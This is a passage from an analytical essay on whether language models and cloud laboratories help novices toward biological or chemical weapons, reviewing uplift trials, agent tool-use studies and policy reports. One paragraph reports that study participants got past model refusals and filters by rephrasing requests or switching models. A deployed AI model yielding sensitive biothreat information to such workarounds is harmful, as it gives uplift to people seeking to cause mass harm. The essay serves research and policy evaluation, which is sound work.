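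IBM and Emerald supervised their platforms. Nobody supervises an OT-2 in a private room, but it only moves liquids. In 2023 it was therefore hard for a user to have both privacy and a well-equipped laboratory.

Policymakers have worried most about this last assumption. In a report covered by Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the US Department of Homeland Security still considered access to a laboratory a hurdle, but warned that cloud laboratories could let someone develop parts of a weapon in secret. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats cloud laboratories as a problem for export controls because governments designed the controls mainly for goods and technology that cross borders, and a remote customer can use the equipment without importing it.

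Carter and colleagues recommend that cloud laboratories, among other suppliers, check that their customers are legitimate. The Coscientist and ChemCrow papers somewhat strengthen the case for these checks, because a customer needs one less skill when a program writes the laboratory's code. The recommendation doesn't depend on either paper, though, since a trained scientist could misuse a cloud laboratory without a language model.

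The urgency of the screening depends partly on how many such laboratories exist. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to inflated counts and warns that exaggeration could alienate biosecurity's allies. It quotes an official US definition, which requires a cloud laboratory to be highly automated, offer varied ways to make and analyse things across the life sciences, and accept experiments remotely through software. A room with one OT-2 doesn't meet that definition, and RoboRXN probably doesn't either, because it only does chemistry.

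### What novices managed at the bench and at the computer

Someone planning a weapon doesn't need a robot if a model can teach a person to do the work. Testing this means measuring uplift, the improvement a model offers over existing resources. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* adopted the principle that risk from AI should be measured this way. Neither 2023 paper made such a comparison.

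In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the most direct test, a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biological laboratory work with or without language models. Of those with models, 5.2 per cent completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The models dated from mid-2025 and were far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023.

The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be to nearly tripling it. About 95 per cent of participants failed in both groups, which is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

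Language models helped novices a lot on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each worked either with or without models throughout. The group without models could use the internet, with AI search summaries switched off.

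The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and the longest took up to 13 hours. Participants who could program worked on one of the eight, the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench). Across all eight, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds rather than of scores. Scores rose only about fourfold on the benchmark with the largest gain, and an average gain would normally be smaller than that. If 10 per cent of answers were right without models, odds 4.16 times higher would mean that about 32 per cent were right with them, which is still a large improvement.

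Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, so this doesn't show that the novices knew more than the experts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues conclude that people were not using the models as effectively as they could.

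A likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is that a model can supply an answer in text but can't hold a pipette or notice that a culture looks wrong. Carter and colleagues had listed this practical knowledge among the remaining barriers in 2023. The age of the models can't explain the difference, because both studies used models from about the same time. However, the tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that practical knowledge was the cause.

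Most tests of laboratory skill still use text. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing protocols for chemistry and biology. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used software to score such protocols and cautioned that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study. An automated grader had already made a serious mistake in ChemCrow's evaluation, where GPT-4 gave high marks to a synthesis that could not work. The novice trial also suggests that a good protocol score doesn't guarantee success in the lab.

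### Agents that operate biological tools

In 2023 the UK government cited ChemCrow for the idea that a language model could run specialised AI systems for people who lacked the skill. In June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested this in biology. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, they gave agents built on seven models two kinds of task.

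The agents first had to choose the right tool for a job. When a question described what a tool should do, many of the models scored close to 80 per cent. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic design problem and they had to work out which function it required. ChemCrow avoided much of this difficulty by using IBM's planner, because a request to make a compound leads straight to the synthesis tool.

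The agents then had to run two tools themselves, one that predicts which changes help a virus escape the immune system and one that designs proteins. They could often do so, but most were inconsistent, and success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes the agents made when working on their own. Adding biological detail to the prompt didn't reliably help, so even an expert user might not know what information the agent needed.

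These were computer tasks, and nobody made the proteins. Lee, Worland and colleagues describe the tasks as simple test cases and see the results as a reason for further testing. The results support the government's claim about accessibility better than ChemCrow did, because the tools were biological and the agents had to work from the tools' own code. The results don't show that an agent can design something dangerous.

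The closed models, whose developers control access, often refused the riskier questions or were blocked by a filter. In the study of novices, however, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Those participants could rephrase a request or switch to another model, while an agent may stop when it is refused. Counting refusals therefore probably overstates how well they would hold back a patient person.

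### Worried and sceptical readings

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons have been falling for nearly a century, and that language models could soon make information drastically easier to find. RAND's *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, by researchers from RAND and Johns Hopkins University, calls for much more testing than the handful of efforts then under way. People can share this concern without thinking Coscientist was dangerous in 2023, as long as they expect the separate pieces to improve and become easier to combine.

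American policymakers were already considering the combination of AI and automated laboratories in 2024, when a congressional commission sponsored the workshop behind the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024).

Sceptics can point out that the evidence for each piece comes from easy cases, and that information was never the main obstacle. The novice trial supports them, since people with very capable models mostly failed at the lab work. Lim made a similar point about GPT-4 the month it was released. The UK government's judgement that the effect was limited has held up reasonably well for the models it described.

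The trial also supports the worried side, because if beginners fail mainly at the handwork, a machine that does it matters more than a better chatbot. Coscientist and ChemCrow were early attempts to automate that work, but they provide little evidence on this point because people prepared the materials and the chemistry was forgiving. The work with GPT-5.4 and Maria went much further, but expert chemists selected the proposals and helped to prepare the reagents. Hong's participants had models but did the laboratory work themselves, and Zhang's never entered a laboratory. Neither study measured what a novice could do with both a model and an automated laboratory.
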